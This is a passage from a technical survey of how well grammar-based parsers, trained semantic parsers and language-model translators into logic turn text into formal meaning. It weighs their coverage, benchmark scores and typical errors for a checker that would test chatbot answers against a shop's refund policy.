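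A more serious limitation is that the grammar's developers had studied these same texts. WikiWoods describes how going through the Wikipedia articles sentence by sentence led to new rules, including one for phrases such as "context sensitive grammars". A company's documents would contain problems that nobody has fixed yet.

DELPH-IN, the research group that maintains the English Resource Grammar, reports on its release page that the 2023 version has 93.77% "syntactic coverage" on 100,000 items from the treebank. The release notes do not define the term, so this figure too may include sentences for which every analysis is wrong. The documentation for the 2025 release puts coverage at 94% of reasonably well-edited text.

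Coverage still drops for very long sentences. In a 2024 run on 1,993 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, Flickinger found an analysis for 95.9% overall and for at least 96% in every length group up to 35 words. The rate was about 76% for sentences of 41 to 50 words.

The grammar also lacks some ordinary constructions. Flickinger ran it on the example sentences in the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, a reference work of about 1,800 pages, and it parsed 94.7% of the 14,150 grammatical ones. The gaps include sentences that leave out a repeated verb, such as "I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat", and paired comparatives, such as "The harder the task, the more she relished it." A shop could easily use both patterns in its messages, as in "We sent £300 to your card and £500 to your bank account" or "The sooner you return it, the sooner we pay."

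### Text written by language models

A checker would mostly process text written by language models, and the ERG parses their news writing more often than it parses journalists'. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) used the ERG to compare the style of *New York Times* journalists with that of six models from 2023. Another team had built the dataset by giving the models the headline and first three words of each article to continue, and had included the newspaper's own opening paragraphs. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the journalists used a wider variety of constructions than any of the models, but did not report how many of the models' sentences the grammar could parse.

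Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, supply those figures and add six newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3:

| Writer | Sentences with an analysis | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 93.4% | 22 |
| Six models from 2023 | 96.4–97.7% | 18–19 |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 94.8% | 22 |
| Six newer models | 97.9–98.5% | 26–30 |

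The newer models wrote longer sentences than the journalists did, but the grammar parsed the models' sentences more easily. Gude and colleagues attribute this to the models' regular writing, which kept to constructions that the grammar handles well and contained few sentence fragments.

These rates count every sentence that received any analysis, and neither study had a person check whether the analyses were correct. The newer models' sentences averaged 26 words or more. In the 2010 Wikipedia test, only about a third of the top-ranked analyses for sentences of that length were fully correct. The ranking model has improved since then, and regular prose may be easier to parse and its analyses easier to rank, but nobody has measured the improvement on this kind of text.

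News paragraphs are also unlike much of what chatbots write. The prompt for the newer models specified a single paragraph with no title or bullets. A typical chatbot answer to a technical question may have headings, nested lists, a table and a block of code, and neither study included any of these. The ERG has some rules that would help, including those for numbered items and about 35 for sentence fragments. WikiWoods kept the markup for lists, headings and italics, because parsing sometimes depends on it. For example, "*One* can stand in for *new car*" is ungrammatical unless the italics show that the sentence is about the words themselves. But the WikiWoods team deleted tables and displayed code before parsing, so its 85% figure does not cover them.

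Pareschi's results suggest that technical prose may be harder even without the formatting. After parsing, his system used hand-written templates to turn each analysis into a logical formula, which succeeded for 99.5% of conversational sentences and 94.6% of technical ones. An older set of templates worked for only 40.3% of all the sentences because it mishandled commas, hyphens and possessives, which are common in the models' writing.

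Parsing is also slow. The ERG took an average of 4.6 seconds of processor time per sentence on GPT-4o's news text, and 54 seconds for sentences of 46 to 50 words. At the average rate, a 20-sentence answer would take about a minute and a half on one processor. That may be fast enough for auditing a day's conversations overnight, but not for checking a reply before the customer sees it, unless the operator parses many sentences in parallel.

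### From sentences to whole answers

If each sentence has a 94% chance of getting an analysis, and the chances are independent, then the probability that all 20 sentences of an answer get one is 0.94 to the 20th power, or about 29%. The same calculation for other figures gives:

| Measure | One sentence | All of 5 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any analysis, well-edited text, 2025 version | 94% | 73% | 29% |
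| Any analysis, GPT-4o news text | 98.5% | 93% | 74% |
| A correct analysis among those returned, Wikipedia, 2018 version | 89% | 56% | 10% |
| A correct analysis ranked first, Wikipedia, 2010 version | 57% | 6% | Under 0.01% |

The table assumes that sentences fail to parse independently of each other, but failures probably cluster, because the same writer or subject tends to produce the same difficult constructions. More answers would then parse completely than the table shows, and the others would have more gaps. The average would still be 1.2 gaps per 20 sentences at a 94% rate.

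How much a gap in coverage matters depends on which sentence fails to parse. Nothing is lost if the checker cannot parse "Happy to help!", but it may miss a condition on a promise if it parses "You'll get the £800" and cannot parse the next sentence, which says that a manager has to sign it off first. Because a program cannot tell what an unparsed sentence contains, a cautious checker would not approve any answer that has one. If 94% of sentences parse and failures are independent, such a checker could approve at most 29% of 20-sentence answers, however good their content.

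### Fragments and bridges

A system can avoid these gaps by returning partial analyses. When no analysis spans the whole sentence, broad-coverage grammars in the tradition of Lexical-Functional Grammar, another formal theory of syntax, return well-formed pieces, such as a noun phrase and a clause, without connecting them. Coverage then approaches 100%, but the figure includes sentences that the grammar has only partly analyzed.

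Kakkonen and Sutinen therefore counted incomplete analyses separately. On average, their five parsers failed outright on 0.8% of sentences and returned an incomplete analysis for 10.5%. Complete analyses fell from 94.4% of sentences in newspapers to 79.2% in religious texts. For MINIPAR, the only one of the five with a hand-written grammar, the share of complete analyses fell from 88% to 34.4%, mostly because it failed to connect an opening "And" or "Or" to the rest of the sentence.

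*Robust Parsing in HPSG* (Flickinger and Packard, 2015) proposed a method called bridging for the ERG, which is based on the theory of Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG). The method adds two rules. One marks any complete phrase as available for bridging, and the other joins any two such phrases. Each join adds a predication named "bridge" to the MRS, with the two phrases as its arguments. The result is a single connected structure in the usual format, but "bridge" means only that the two phrases are related in some way.

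These rules permit an enormous number of bad analyses, so the method depends on the ranking model to rank ordinary ones higher. Flickinger and Packard trained a model on 500 newspaper sentences and tested it on another 500. It almost always chose an ordinary analysis when a good one was available. For sentences outside the grammar, another method that produces approximate analyses with a statistical grammar gave better results but needed more computing power. The 2018 release of the ERG includes both methods, with bridging off by default.

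A bridged analysis could cause a checker to miss a violation. Suppose no manager has approved an £800 refund, and the chatbot writes, "We sent £300 to your card and £500 to your bank account." The ERG lacks the construction that supplies the missing second "sent". With bridging on, the parser might analyze "We sent £300 to your card" correctly and attach the rest with a bridge. The mapping rule would then find only one payment of £300, which is below the £500 limit, and the check would pass a refund that breaks the policy. Without bridging, the parser would return nothing and the checker would abstain.

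The checker could search each MRS for the "bridge" predication and abstain whenever it appears. It would then approve no more answers than before, but a human reviewer could use the partial analysis to see which part of the sentence the grammar had failed to connect.

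## Parsers trained on annotated meanings

A trained parser learns from sentences that annotators have paired with graphs, instead of relying on grammar rules. It can produce a graph for almost any input, including fragments and ungrammatical strings. A precision grammar returns nothing when its rules don't cover a sentence, and that failure serves as a warning. A checker that uses a trained parser loses this warning and can't tell from the graph's appearance whether it is correct.

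### How a parser learns to build graphs

Buys and Blunsom (2017), in *Robust Incremental Neural Semantic Graph Parsing*, built an early parser of this kind for MRS. Their training data were 35,315 *Wall Street Journal* sentences with analyses that the ERG had produced and annotators had approved. They converted each analysis into a series of steps that builds it from left to right. For "A manager approved the refund", leaving out the articles, the steps are roughly:

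1. Create the node "manager".
2. Create the node "approve".
3. Link "approve" to "manager" as its first argument.
4. Create the node "refund".
5. Link "approve" to "refund" as its second argument.

At each point in training, a neural network gives every possible next step a probability, based on the sentence and the steps so far. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the annotated step more probable. On a new sentence, the parser takes the most probable step each time. Some step always has the highest probability, even when all the options are poor, so the parser doesn't get stuck.

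This parser scored 86.69 out of 100 on Smatch, a measure of how closely a graph matches the annotators' reference graph. ACE, a program that parses with the ERG, scored 93.50. The trained parser was faster, processing 529 words and punctuation marks per second while ACE processed about seven. But the test left out the roughly 15% of the newspaper's sentences for which the ERG had no acceptable analysis, so the scores don't measure how well the trained parser would have handled them. A parser that always produces a graph would be most useful for those sentences.

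Trained parsers soon caught up with ACE. In *A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2019) reported that their trained parser scored 95.05 and ACE scored 93.69 on the same collection, using a simplified form of MRS.

Many later parsers treat the task as translation. An AMR graph can be written as bracketed text, so a language model can learn to write it much as it would learn to write French. AMRBart, a 2022 parser based on the language model BART, works this way and scores 84 on the test set of AMR 3.0, the standard collection of about 59,000 annotated English sentences.

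### What a Smatch score counts

Smatch breaks each graph into triples, each of which states one fact about a node or a link. Take "The shop did not pay the customer":

```
(p / pay-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (s / shop)
   :ARG2 (c / customer))
```

This graph has six triples. Three identify the nodes (p is a paying, s is a shop and c is a customer), two give the roles (s is the payer and c is the one paid), and the last is the minus sign on p. The Smatch score is twice the number of matching triples divided by the total number of triples in both graphs, usually multiplied by 100. Because graphs may use different variable names, Smatch looks for the pairing of variables that gives the most matches.

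Suppose a parser leaves out the minus sign. Its graph now means that the shop paid. All five of its triples match the reference, so the score is 2 × 5 / (5 + 6), or 91. If the parser instead keeps the minus sign but swaps the shop and the customer, four of the six triples match and the score is 67. In longer sentences the same mistakes cost less:

| Triples in the reference graph | Score with the negation missing | Score with two roles swapped |
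|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91 | 67 |
| 15 | 97 | 87 |
| 30 | 98 | 93 |
| 60 | 99 | 97 |

Real parsers make both kinds of mistake. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* shows a graph in which AMRBart made a teacher the one who left, when the sentence was about a student leaving. Groschwitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023) report in *AMR Parsing is Far from Solved* that AMRBart scored only 73 on negation, 11 points below its overall score, and a graph that is correct except for a missing "not" is useless to a solver.

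Harmless differences can also lower a score sharply. *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) gives two graphs for "Looking over to the flag" that a human judge accepted but that scored only 20, because they used a different sense of "look" from the reference.

### How many graphs a person would accept

Parsers already score as well as people on Smatch. When Banarescu and colleagues compared individual annotators' graphs with an agreed version, the average score was 83 for news and 79 for web text. Recent parsers score between 82 and 84.

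Opitz and Frank therefore had an annotator judge the graphs directly. They took 200 sentences from AMR 3.0 and 200 from the children's book *The Little Prince*, and parsed each with two strong parsers, one based on BART and one on a similar model, T5. The annotator could accept a graph that departed very slightly from the sentence's meaning. On AMR 3.0, the annotator accepted 62% of each parser's graphs. On *The Little Prince*, the annotator accepted 58% of the BART parser's graphs and 69% of the T5 parser's. One rejected graph had a Smatch score of 88, even though it left out the awakening from a sentence about someone's amazement at being awakened by an odd little voice.

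These percentages probably make the parsers look worse than they are. Opitz and Frank chose sentences for which the two parsers had produced different graphs, which leaves out the easy ones. On the AMR 3.0 part of the sample, the parsers' Smatch scores were only 75 and 77. Even so, parsers with human-level scores made serious errors in a large share of their graphs.

Other automatic measures don't solve the problem. On *The Little Prince*, the annotator accepted T5's graphs 11 percentage points more often than BART's, but the two parsers' scores differed by no more than three points on any automatic measure. These measures included SemBLEU, which compares longer chains of linked nodes. *Putting Meaning Back* recommends SemBLEU because it is more sensitive than Smatch to errors in who did what.

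In the 2010 Wikipedia test, the ERG returned nothing for roughly half of the sentences it seriously failed on, so a checker would have known about those failures. The AMR parsers returned a graph for every sentence, but between 31% and 42% of the graphs were unacceptable, with nothing to mark which ones. The results aren't directly comparable, because the texts, notations and judges were different and the AMR sample was unusually hard.

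### Which constructions go wrong

Cao and colleagues compared the kinds of error that ACE and their trained parser made. The figures are percentages correct, for the whole construction or for the link in question:

| Construction | Example | ACE with the ERG | Trained parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of several words | "Donald Trump" | 83 | 91 |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the lead Brooklyn has held" | 60 | 75 |
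| Third argument of a verb | The recipient in "gave a voucher to the customer" | 83 | 72 |
| "It" that refers to nothing | "It is suggested that the flight was canceled" | 91 | 74 |
| First of two verbs that share an object | "supported and worked with other scientists" | 43 | 32 |
| "Way" construction | "Frank dug his way out of prison" | 7 | 4 |

The trained parser did well on patterns involving neighboring words, which it could learn from fairly few examples. The grammar did better where its writers had described a pattern explicitly, as with "it". Neither could handle the "way" construction, which appeared in none of the training sentences. Training the parser on more newspaper text of the same kind barely improved its results on such rare patterns.

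Shared objects matter more in policies, such as "managers approve and sign off on all refunds above £500". If the parser links the refunds only to "sign off on", the resulting rule doesn't specify what managers have to approve.

Groschwitz and colleagues built GrAPES, a more detailed test for AMR with 36 categories. For each sentence, it checks only the part of the graph that the category concerns. For example, in "The mechanic ran across the room to the centrifuge and turned it off", a parser might fail to link the running to the centrifuge. The graph would still get a Smatch score of 92 if everything else were right, but GrAPES would give it zero for attachment.

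AMRBart attached such phrases correctly 66% of the time. It found only 39% of the links that depend on using context to work out who or what a word such as "his" or "it" refers to. A shop's checker would need to do both. For example, in "The customer showed the manager her receipt", "her" could refer to the customer or the manager, and the checker would need to know whose receipt it was. AMRBart also chose the wrong sense about 10% of the time for common verbs with several senses, and the average test sentence contains about one such verb.

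### New combinations, new words and new kinds of text

People who understand "the manager approved the refund" and "the customer said that it rained" can also understand "the customer said that the assistant thought that the manager approved the refund". Tests of compositional generalization measure whether a parser can also understand familiar words in new combinations. COGS (2020) is a well-known example, and SLOG (2023) extends it to harder structures. Both use artificial sentences and deliberately limit what the training data contain.

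BART, fine-tuned on COGS, got none of the deeper chains of "that" clauses entirely right, according to an earlier study that Groschwitz and colleagues cite. AMRBart got 63% right on the similar GrAPES category, where the chains are up to ten clauses deep. Groschwitz and colleagues suggest that AMRBart's more varied training data helped. It got only 17% right when the chains also contained a relative clause, and 13% when they contained a pronoun as well. For strings of adjectives, such as "a strange big antique square dark container", it got 98% right. The categories had similar sentence lengths, so length alone can't explain the differences.

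New words are a much more common problem than sentences ten clauses deep, which people rarely write and a shop's chatbot should avoid. AMRBart produced the right label for only 45% of the words that were missing from its training data. It never chose the right sense of a verb if it had not seen that sense in training, because PropBank's sense numbers are arbitrary. For example, a parser has to look up the senses of "dry" to label the word as sense 04 in "a dry sense of humor".

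A parser's improvement on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2025) tested a new training method on AMR 3.0, the standard test, and on 143 sentences from *The Little Prince*. The method raised the parser's score from 79.6 to 81.9 on AMR 3.0, but only from 78.1 to 78.3 on the book. SPRING, an older parser based on BART, scored 80.2 on AMR 3.0 and 81.1 on the book. Someone choosing between the two parsers by their AMR 3.0 scores would therefore have picked the worse one for the book.

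### Parsers built on large language models

Barta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a small open model with a billion parameters, on AMR 3.0, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several graphs for each sentence, and the training procedure rewarded graphs that were readable, gave verbs only the roles PropBank allows, numbered the members of any "and" or "or" correctly, and matched the reference graph more closely, as measured by Smatch.

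A program can check the first three without knowing what the sentence means. After training, more than 99% of the verbs on AMR 3.0 had only permitted roles, up from 96.5%. But the share of correct links stayed at 64% for passive sentences and at 25% for pronouns and other words that depend on context. Training a parser to produce well-formed output therefore reduces the errors that a simple format check can catch but leaves many errors of meaning.

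Larger fine-tuned models are not clearly better parsers. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, fine-tuned four models with between two and eight billion parameters, and their Smatch scores ranged from 78 to 80. A three-billion-parameter Llama scored highest. Ho also measured how often each model's output was a valid graph. For graphs twelve levels deep, the rate was 93% for Phi-3.5, 76% for Llama 3.2 and 64% for Gemma 2.

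Invalid output is useful because the checker can detect it and abstain, just as it does when the ERG finds no analysis. Researchers often repair such output instead. In *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*, Li and Fowlie (2025) used a script that closes missing brackets and joins separate graphs, which raised the share of GPT-4o's graphs that were valid from 86% to 98%. Such repairs make sense for a benchmark, but in a checker they would turn a visible failure into a graph that may be wrong.

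Li and Fowlie did not fine-tune GPT-4o. They gave it instructions and five examples with each sentence, and its Smatch score was 60, against 84.6 for the best trained parser. The GrAPES results show where it fell behind:

| | AMRBart (2022) | Llama 3.2, from Barta and colleagues | GPT-4o, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smatch on AMR 3.0 | 84 | 82 | 60 |
| Words rare in the AMR training data | 69 | 65 | 61 |
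| Words absent from it | 45 | 44 | 61 |
| Words that need several nodes, such as "teacher" | 84 | 78 | 14 |
| Ellipsis, where the sentence omits a repeated word | 55 | 48 | 12 |
| Imperatives, such as "Go!" | 66 | 59 | 4 |

GPT-4o handled unfamiliar words better than the trained parsers. It failed mostly on AMR's conventions, such as representing a teacher as a person who teaches. These conventions are hard to guess, and AMR 3.0 has only about 59,000 annotated sentences from which a model could learn them. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model misunderstood the English.

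Earlier models did even worse by a stricter standard. *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (2023) found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced almost no fully accurate graphs, even when given examples. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better on AMR. But Claude Opus 5 almost never matched the annotators exactly in Dan's test with MRS, so learning an unusual notation from a few examples is probably still difficult.

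Results in other languages can be much lower. In *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Vietnamese Abstract Meaning Representation*, Dinh, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several open models, and the best, Qwen3, scored 58.

### Questions to a database

Semantic parsing is most widely used to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Models have seen far more SQL than AMR, and the symbols in a query refer to actual columns in a database, so nobody has to write mapping rules afterwards. A manager at the shop might ask, "Which refunds above £500 did no manager approve?" A correct query would be:

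```
SELECT id FROM refunds
WHERE amount > 500 AND manager IS NULL
```

The database returns an error if the parser outputs a column name that doesn't exist. But a query that leaves out *amount > 500* still runs, and it also returns any unapproved refunds of 500 or less.

A common way to test such a parser is to run its query and a human-written reference query on the same database and compare the results. This avoids penalizing a correct query for its wording, but it can miss errors. If every unapproved refund in the test database happens to be above £500, the query without the limit returns the right list and passes. Testing on several databases with different contents makes missed errors less likely.

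The reference query can also be wrong, which makes the benchmark score less reliable. If its author wrote *amount >= 500* instead of *amount > 500*, a refund of exactly £500 could make a correct answer count as an error, and a parser that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

Rewording a question is a way to test the parser's output without a reference. The manager could also ask, "Which refunds over £500 went out without a manager's approval?" If the two questions produce different lists from the same database, at least one query is wrong, but matching lists don't rule out an error that both queries share.

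### Restoring the warning

A checker that uses a trained parser needs some other way to tell when to abstain. *Automatic Accuracy Prediction for AMR Parsing* (2019) proposes a second model that estimates a graph's Smatch score from the sentence and the graph, without a reference graph. A checker could then discard graphs with low estimates. This might catch badly garbled graphs, but a missing "not" in a graph with 30 triples lowers the true score by only about two points, so even a good estimate would hardly change. The method also estimates separate scores for different aspects of the graph, which would be more useful than the overall score if they were accurate enough for single sentences.

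*Putting Meaning Back* uses a language model to look for errors of meaning directly. A program turns AMRBart's graph back into a sentence, and GPT-4o compares that sentence with the original and repairs the graph where they differ. When also given grammatical information about the sentence, the system found something to repair in 31% of the GrAPES graphs and raised their Smatch score from 80.0 to 82.2. A manual evaluation of one run put its accuracy at 91%.

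A checker could abstain on every graph in which this system finds errors, but it would probably still accept many bad ones. On AMR 3.0, the system found errors in only about 6% of AMRBart's graphs, while Opitz and Frank's annotator rejected 38% of the graphs in their sample from the same collection. Their sample was harder and their parsers were different, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

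## Language models as translators into logic

Most systems built since 2023 skip the general-purpose graph and have a language model write logical formulas directly. This avoids training a parser, and a solver can use the formulas without further conversion.

### From text to a solver's answer

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, set out a procedure that many later systems follow:

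1. The prompt explains the grammar of a formal language, gives one to five worked examples, and ends with a new text and a question about it.
2. The model lists the predicates it will use and writes a formula for each sentence.
3. A solver tries to read the formulas. If it returns an error, the system sends the model the faulty formulas, the error message and examples of common repairs. This repeats until the formulas run or the system reaches a limit.
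4. The solver works out whether the conclusion follows, and a program converts the result into an answer such as "true", "false" or "uncertain".

For the shop's rule, the model might write:

```
Refund(x)     # x is a refund
Over500(x)    # x is for more than £500
Paid(x)       # the shop pays x
Approved(x)   # a manager approved x

# Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval.
∀x (Refund(x) ∧ Over500(x) ∧ Paid(x) → Approved(x))
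```

*SatLM* (2023), a system introduced in the same month as Logic-LM, has the model write its constraints in Python syntax, which is common in training data, with the source text as comments. The solver ignores the comments, but they made the translations more faithful.

Pan and colleagues matched each kind of problem with a suitable solver, and used SatLM's format for the law-school puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers from GPT-4, which either reasoned step by step in English or wrote formulas:

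| Test | Solver | English reasoning | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA: generated chains of simple rules | Pyke | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter: generated facts and rules | Pyke | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| FOLIO: premises and conclusions written by experts | Prover9 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction: puzzles about the order of objects | python-constraint | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT: puzzles from law-school admission tests | Z3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

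Using formulas gave better scores on four of the five tests. On PrOntoQA, the score was more than 15 points lower even though every formula ran, so none of the wrong answers came with an error message.

The last column also includes answers from GPT-4's English reasoning, which the system used in place of the solver when the formulas would not run. On FOLIO, the formulas ran for 79.9% of problems and gave the right answer for 80.4% of those, so the solver correctly answered about 64% of all the problems. A checker would have to abstain on problems whose formulas did not run.

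*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used Prover9 as the solver for every problem. The model translated each problem ten times, and the system discarded translations that would not run and took the most common answer from the rest. With GPT-4, this method scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points above step-by-step reasoning. On FOLIO it scored 72.5% and step-by-step reasoning scored 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models showed no clear benefit from writing formulas and then answering without a solver, so the gains came from the solver's deductions.

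On FOLIO, LINC's "true" and "false" answers were more precise than those from step-by-step reasoning, but its recall was lower. That suits a checker if a missed approval does less harm than a false one.

In 2023, the model usually had to invent the predicates as well as write the formulas. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate tasks. "Every student passed some exam" can be written using a relation between students and exams or a single property, *PassedSomeExam*. Both are correct, but only the relation lets us specify in another formula which exam a student passed. Some newer prompts therefore have the model choose its vocabulary before it writes any formulas. A company's checker can instead supply the vocabulary already used in the company's formal policy.

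### Formulas that run, answer correctly or mean the right thing

Papers use three rates to measure translation quality. The simplest is the share of translations that compile, meaning that the solver can run them. The second is the share for which the solver's result matches the test's official answer. The third is the share of formulas that are faithful to the text, which neither of the other rates measures. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness by having a solver check whether each formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula that a person wrote or approved.

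Recent figures come from Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, who tested 13 small open models, and from two studies by a group at the University of Udine in Italy, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) and Brunello, Curaba and colleagues' *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026). All the results below are for FOLIO:

| Measure | Model and method | Result |
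|---|---|---|
| Formulas run | GPT-4 with Logic-LM, 2023 | 80%, or 86% after repairs |
| Formulas run | Small open models with NL2Logic, 2026 | 99% |
| Right answer, if the formulas run | GPT-4 with Logic-LM, 2023 | 80% |
| Right answer, if the formulas run | Small open models with NL2Logic, 2026 | 26–41% |
| Equivalent to the reference | o3-mini, vocabulary supplied, 2025 | 80% of sentences |
| Equivalent to the corrected reference | Gemma 4 31B, vocabulary supplied, 2026 | 74% of entries |

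The small models' formulas almost always ran, but their answers were about as accurate as random guesses among three options. The same method did much better on ProofWriter's simpler sentences, where Llama 3.1 8B reached 91%.

Repairing formulas that don't run does little to improve the other two rates. Pan and colleagues' repairs got more of GPT-4's FOLIO formulas to run, but accuracy among those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. As with repaired AMR graphs, a formula that runs after repair may still have the wrong meaning.

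A wrong formula can also give the right answer, just as a database query without the £500 limit can return the right list. Brunello and colleagues found a wrong formula in 42.5% of FOLIO's entries, yet a solver using the original formulas reproduced the official answer 82% of the time.

The equivalence figures are the most relevant to a policy checker, because the models received the vocabulary in advance, as they would from a company. The equivalence rate for o3-mini was 94% on 159 logic exercises from a university textbook and 80% on FOLIO's sentences. The FOLIO figure is probably too low, because Brunello and colleagues found faulty reference formulas for 93 of 302 sentences that o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini both consistently got wrong.

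Even so, errors add up over a longer text, as they do in parsing. FOLIO's stories have about six sentences each. If errors were independent, a model that translates 80% of sentences correctly would get about 26% of stories entirely right, and one that translates 94% correctly would get about 69% entirely right.

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Gemma 4 31B is a recent open model but a fairly small one, so stronger models probably do better.

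A poor scoring method can hide errors of meaning. GPT-4 scored about 52% in the original FOLIO study, which counted right answers. It scored around 80% in the study that introduced MALLS, a collection of 28,000 sentences and formulas written by GPT-4, but that study used truth tables that ignore "every" and "some". A formula about *some* country in the EU would get full marks even if the sentence was about *every* country in the EU.

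### Recurring errors

The examples about refunds are invented, and the others come from published translations.

| Error | Text | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | "Every refund needs a manager's approval." | One particular manager has to approve them all. |
| Reversed implication | "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." | Every relaxing vacation includes both. |
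| Lost negation | "Rina is a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug." | Rina is a student who is aware of it. |
| Misplaced negation | "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee." | Alice is not both a student and a coffee lover. |
| Invented premise | "I met a tall man who loved to eat cheese." | Adds that anyone who likes cheese loves it. |
| Inconsistent names | Two rules about high school dances | One uses *highSchoolDance* and the other *highSchoolDances*, which the solver treats as unrelated. |
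| Exclusive "or" read as inclusive | "You can have a refund or a voucher." | The customer can have both. |

People make these errors too. GPT-4 wrote the vacation formula for MALLS, but human experts wrote the formulas about dances for FOLIO. The example about Rina is part of a longer sentence that Putra and colleagues use to demonstrate their method, and their printed formula reverses "aware" and "unaware" throughout. They also report that words with a built-in negation, such as "unaware" and "unable", often cause translation errors. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adds that models may omit part of a sentence or write a formula that fits only the common cases.

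These errors differ in how much harm they do. Inconsistent names mostly lead to missed approvals, because the solver can't connect formulas that belong together and so can't prove the conclusion. Olausson and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the solver could no longer infer that the man was German. Such failures help explain LINC's low recall.

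A reversed implication can make a check pass when it should fail. If the shop's rule is reversed, it guarantees payment once a manager has approved. The promise "You will get the £800" then follows for an approved refund, although it doesn't follow from the rule the shop wrote.

### Building a formula in steps

Some systems divide the translation into smaller steps so that the model has less to get right at once. NL2Logic asks the model only for the outermost part of a sentence, then repeats the question for whatever remains. "Every refund above £500 needs a receipt and a manager's approval" would go roughly like this:

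1. The outermost word is "every", which leaves "If x is a refund above £500, x needs a receipt and a manager's approval."
2. The outermost connection is now "if … then", which leaves a condition and a consequence.
3. The consequence splits at "and" into "x needs a receipt" and "x needs a manager's approval".

The result is a tree. An ordinary program then goes through it twice, first to declare every symbol and then to write the code for the solver. Almost all the formulas run because the model never writes that code, so it can't leave a bracket open or use an undeclared symbol.

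The effect of NL2Logic on answers depends on the model. Putra and colleagues compared it with grammar-constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only words that the formal grammar allows at each point. On FOLIO, NL2Logic raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 17% to 38%, but it lowered Gemma 2 27B's from 61% to 40%, even though more of Gemma's formulas ran.

One likely reason is that NL2Logic translates each sentence separately. Given the premise "John is the father of Alice" and the conclusion "John is the parent of Alice", it produces two unrelated predicates, *father* and *parent*. A strong model that sees the whole text at once could connect them.

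The system in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds such connections on purpose. It splits an argument into a claim and what supposedly follows from it, identifies the people, things and properties involved, and uses a smaller language model to determine which properties imply others. The premise about liking and loving cheese in the table above came from this last step. If the solver finds that the conclusion does not follow, the system labels the argument a fallacy.

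Using GPT-4o, the system caught 80% of the fallacies in a set from climate news, while GPT-4o caught 42% when asked directly. On textbook-style fallacies, mostly from quiz websites, the system caught 82% and GPT-4o caught 96% when asked directly. The system's accuracy was about the same on both sets, so it was more consistent than asking GPT-4o directly.

Fine-tuning is another way to improve a translator. LogicLLaMA is a small Llama model trained on MALLS, partly with rewards for formulas that resembled the references. According to Brunello and colleagues' survey, fine-tuned small models can match the best results on the kind of text they were trained for and cost less to run, while large reasoning models translate well from a simple prompt if they are given the vocabulary. The survey does not name a best method, because papers use different tests and the tests contain too many errors. A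 model trained on MALLS may also learn its errors, such as reversed implications.

### Sentences with more than one correct formula

Comparing a translation with a single reference assumes that each sentence has only one correct meaning. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two reviewers with training in logic tested this assumption on 275 FOLIO entries and the first 100 sentences of the MALLS test set, which people had supposedly already checked. Each reviewer judged half the entries and then checked the other's half. They called a sentence ambiguous if a reader could defend two or more non-equivalent formulas with the vocabulary fixed. They disagreed about ambiguity on 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS sentences, and settled each case by discussion.

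| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | 17.8% | 51% |
| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% |
| Wrong formula that was nevertheless well-formed | 32% | 39% |

The 51% figure partly reflects the reviewers' strict standard. They counted "Some pets are not mammals" as ambiguous because it could mean at least one pet or at least two, a difference that would rarely matter in practice. They also counted "A child has a mother" because it could in theory be about one particular child. For comparison, they found only 8.4% of 213 textbook exercises ambiguous.

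The word "if" can also cause errors in a policy check, because it can introduce one way to qualify or the only way. Suppose the shop writes, "We pay refunds above £500 if a manager approves them." Read literally, this guarantees payment after approval but doesn't forbid payment without it. Most shops would mean to forbid it as well. If the translator picks the literal reading, the check would let an unapproved refund through. But a benchmark that uses the literal formula as its reference would mark the reading most shops intend as wrong.

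Correcting the references and setting aside ambiguous entries changed the models' scores considerably. On FOLIO, Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 50.9% to 74.2% with corrected references, and to 82.7% on the unambiguous entries. On MALLS, it rose from 66% to 86%, and to 93.9% on the unambiguous sentences. But GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model did slightly worse on the unambiguous MALLS sentences than on the full corrected set, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the weaker models' errors.

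Scope ambiguities may be even more common in ordinary prose. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) cites an earlier collection of 2,000 sentences from Simple Wikipedia, about half of which had more than one possible quantifier scope.

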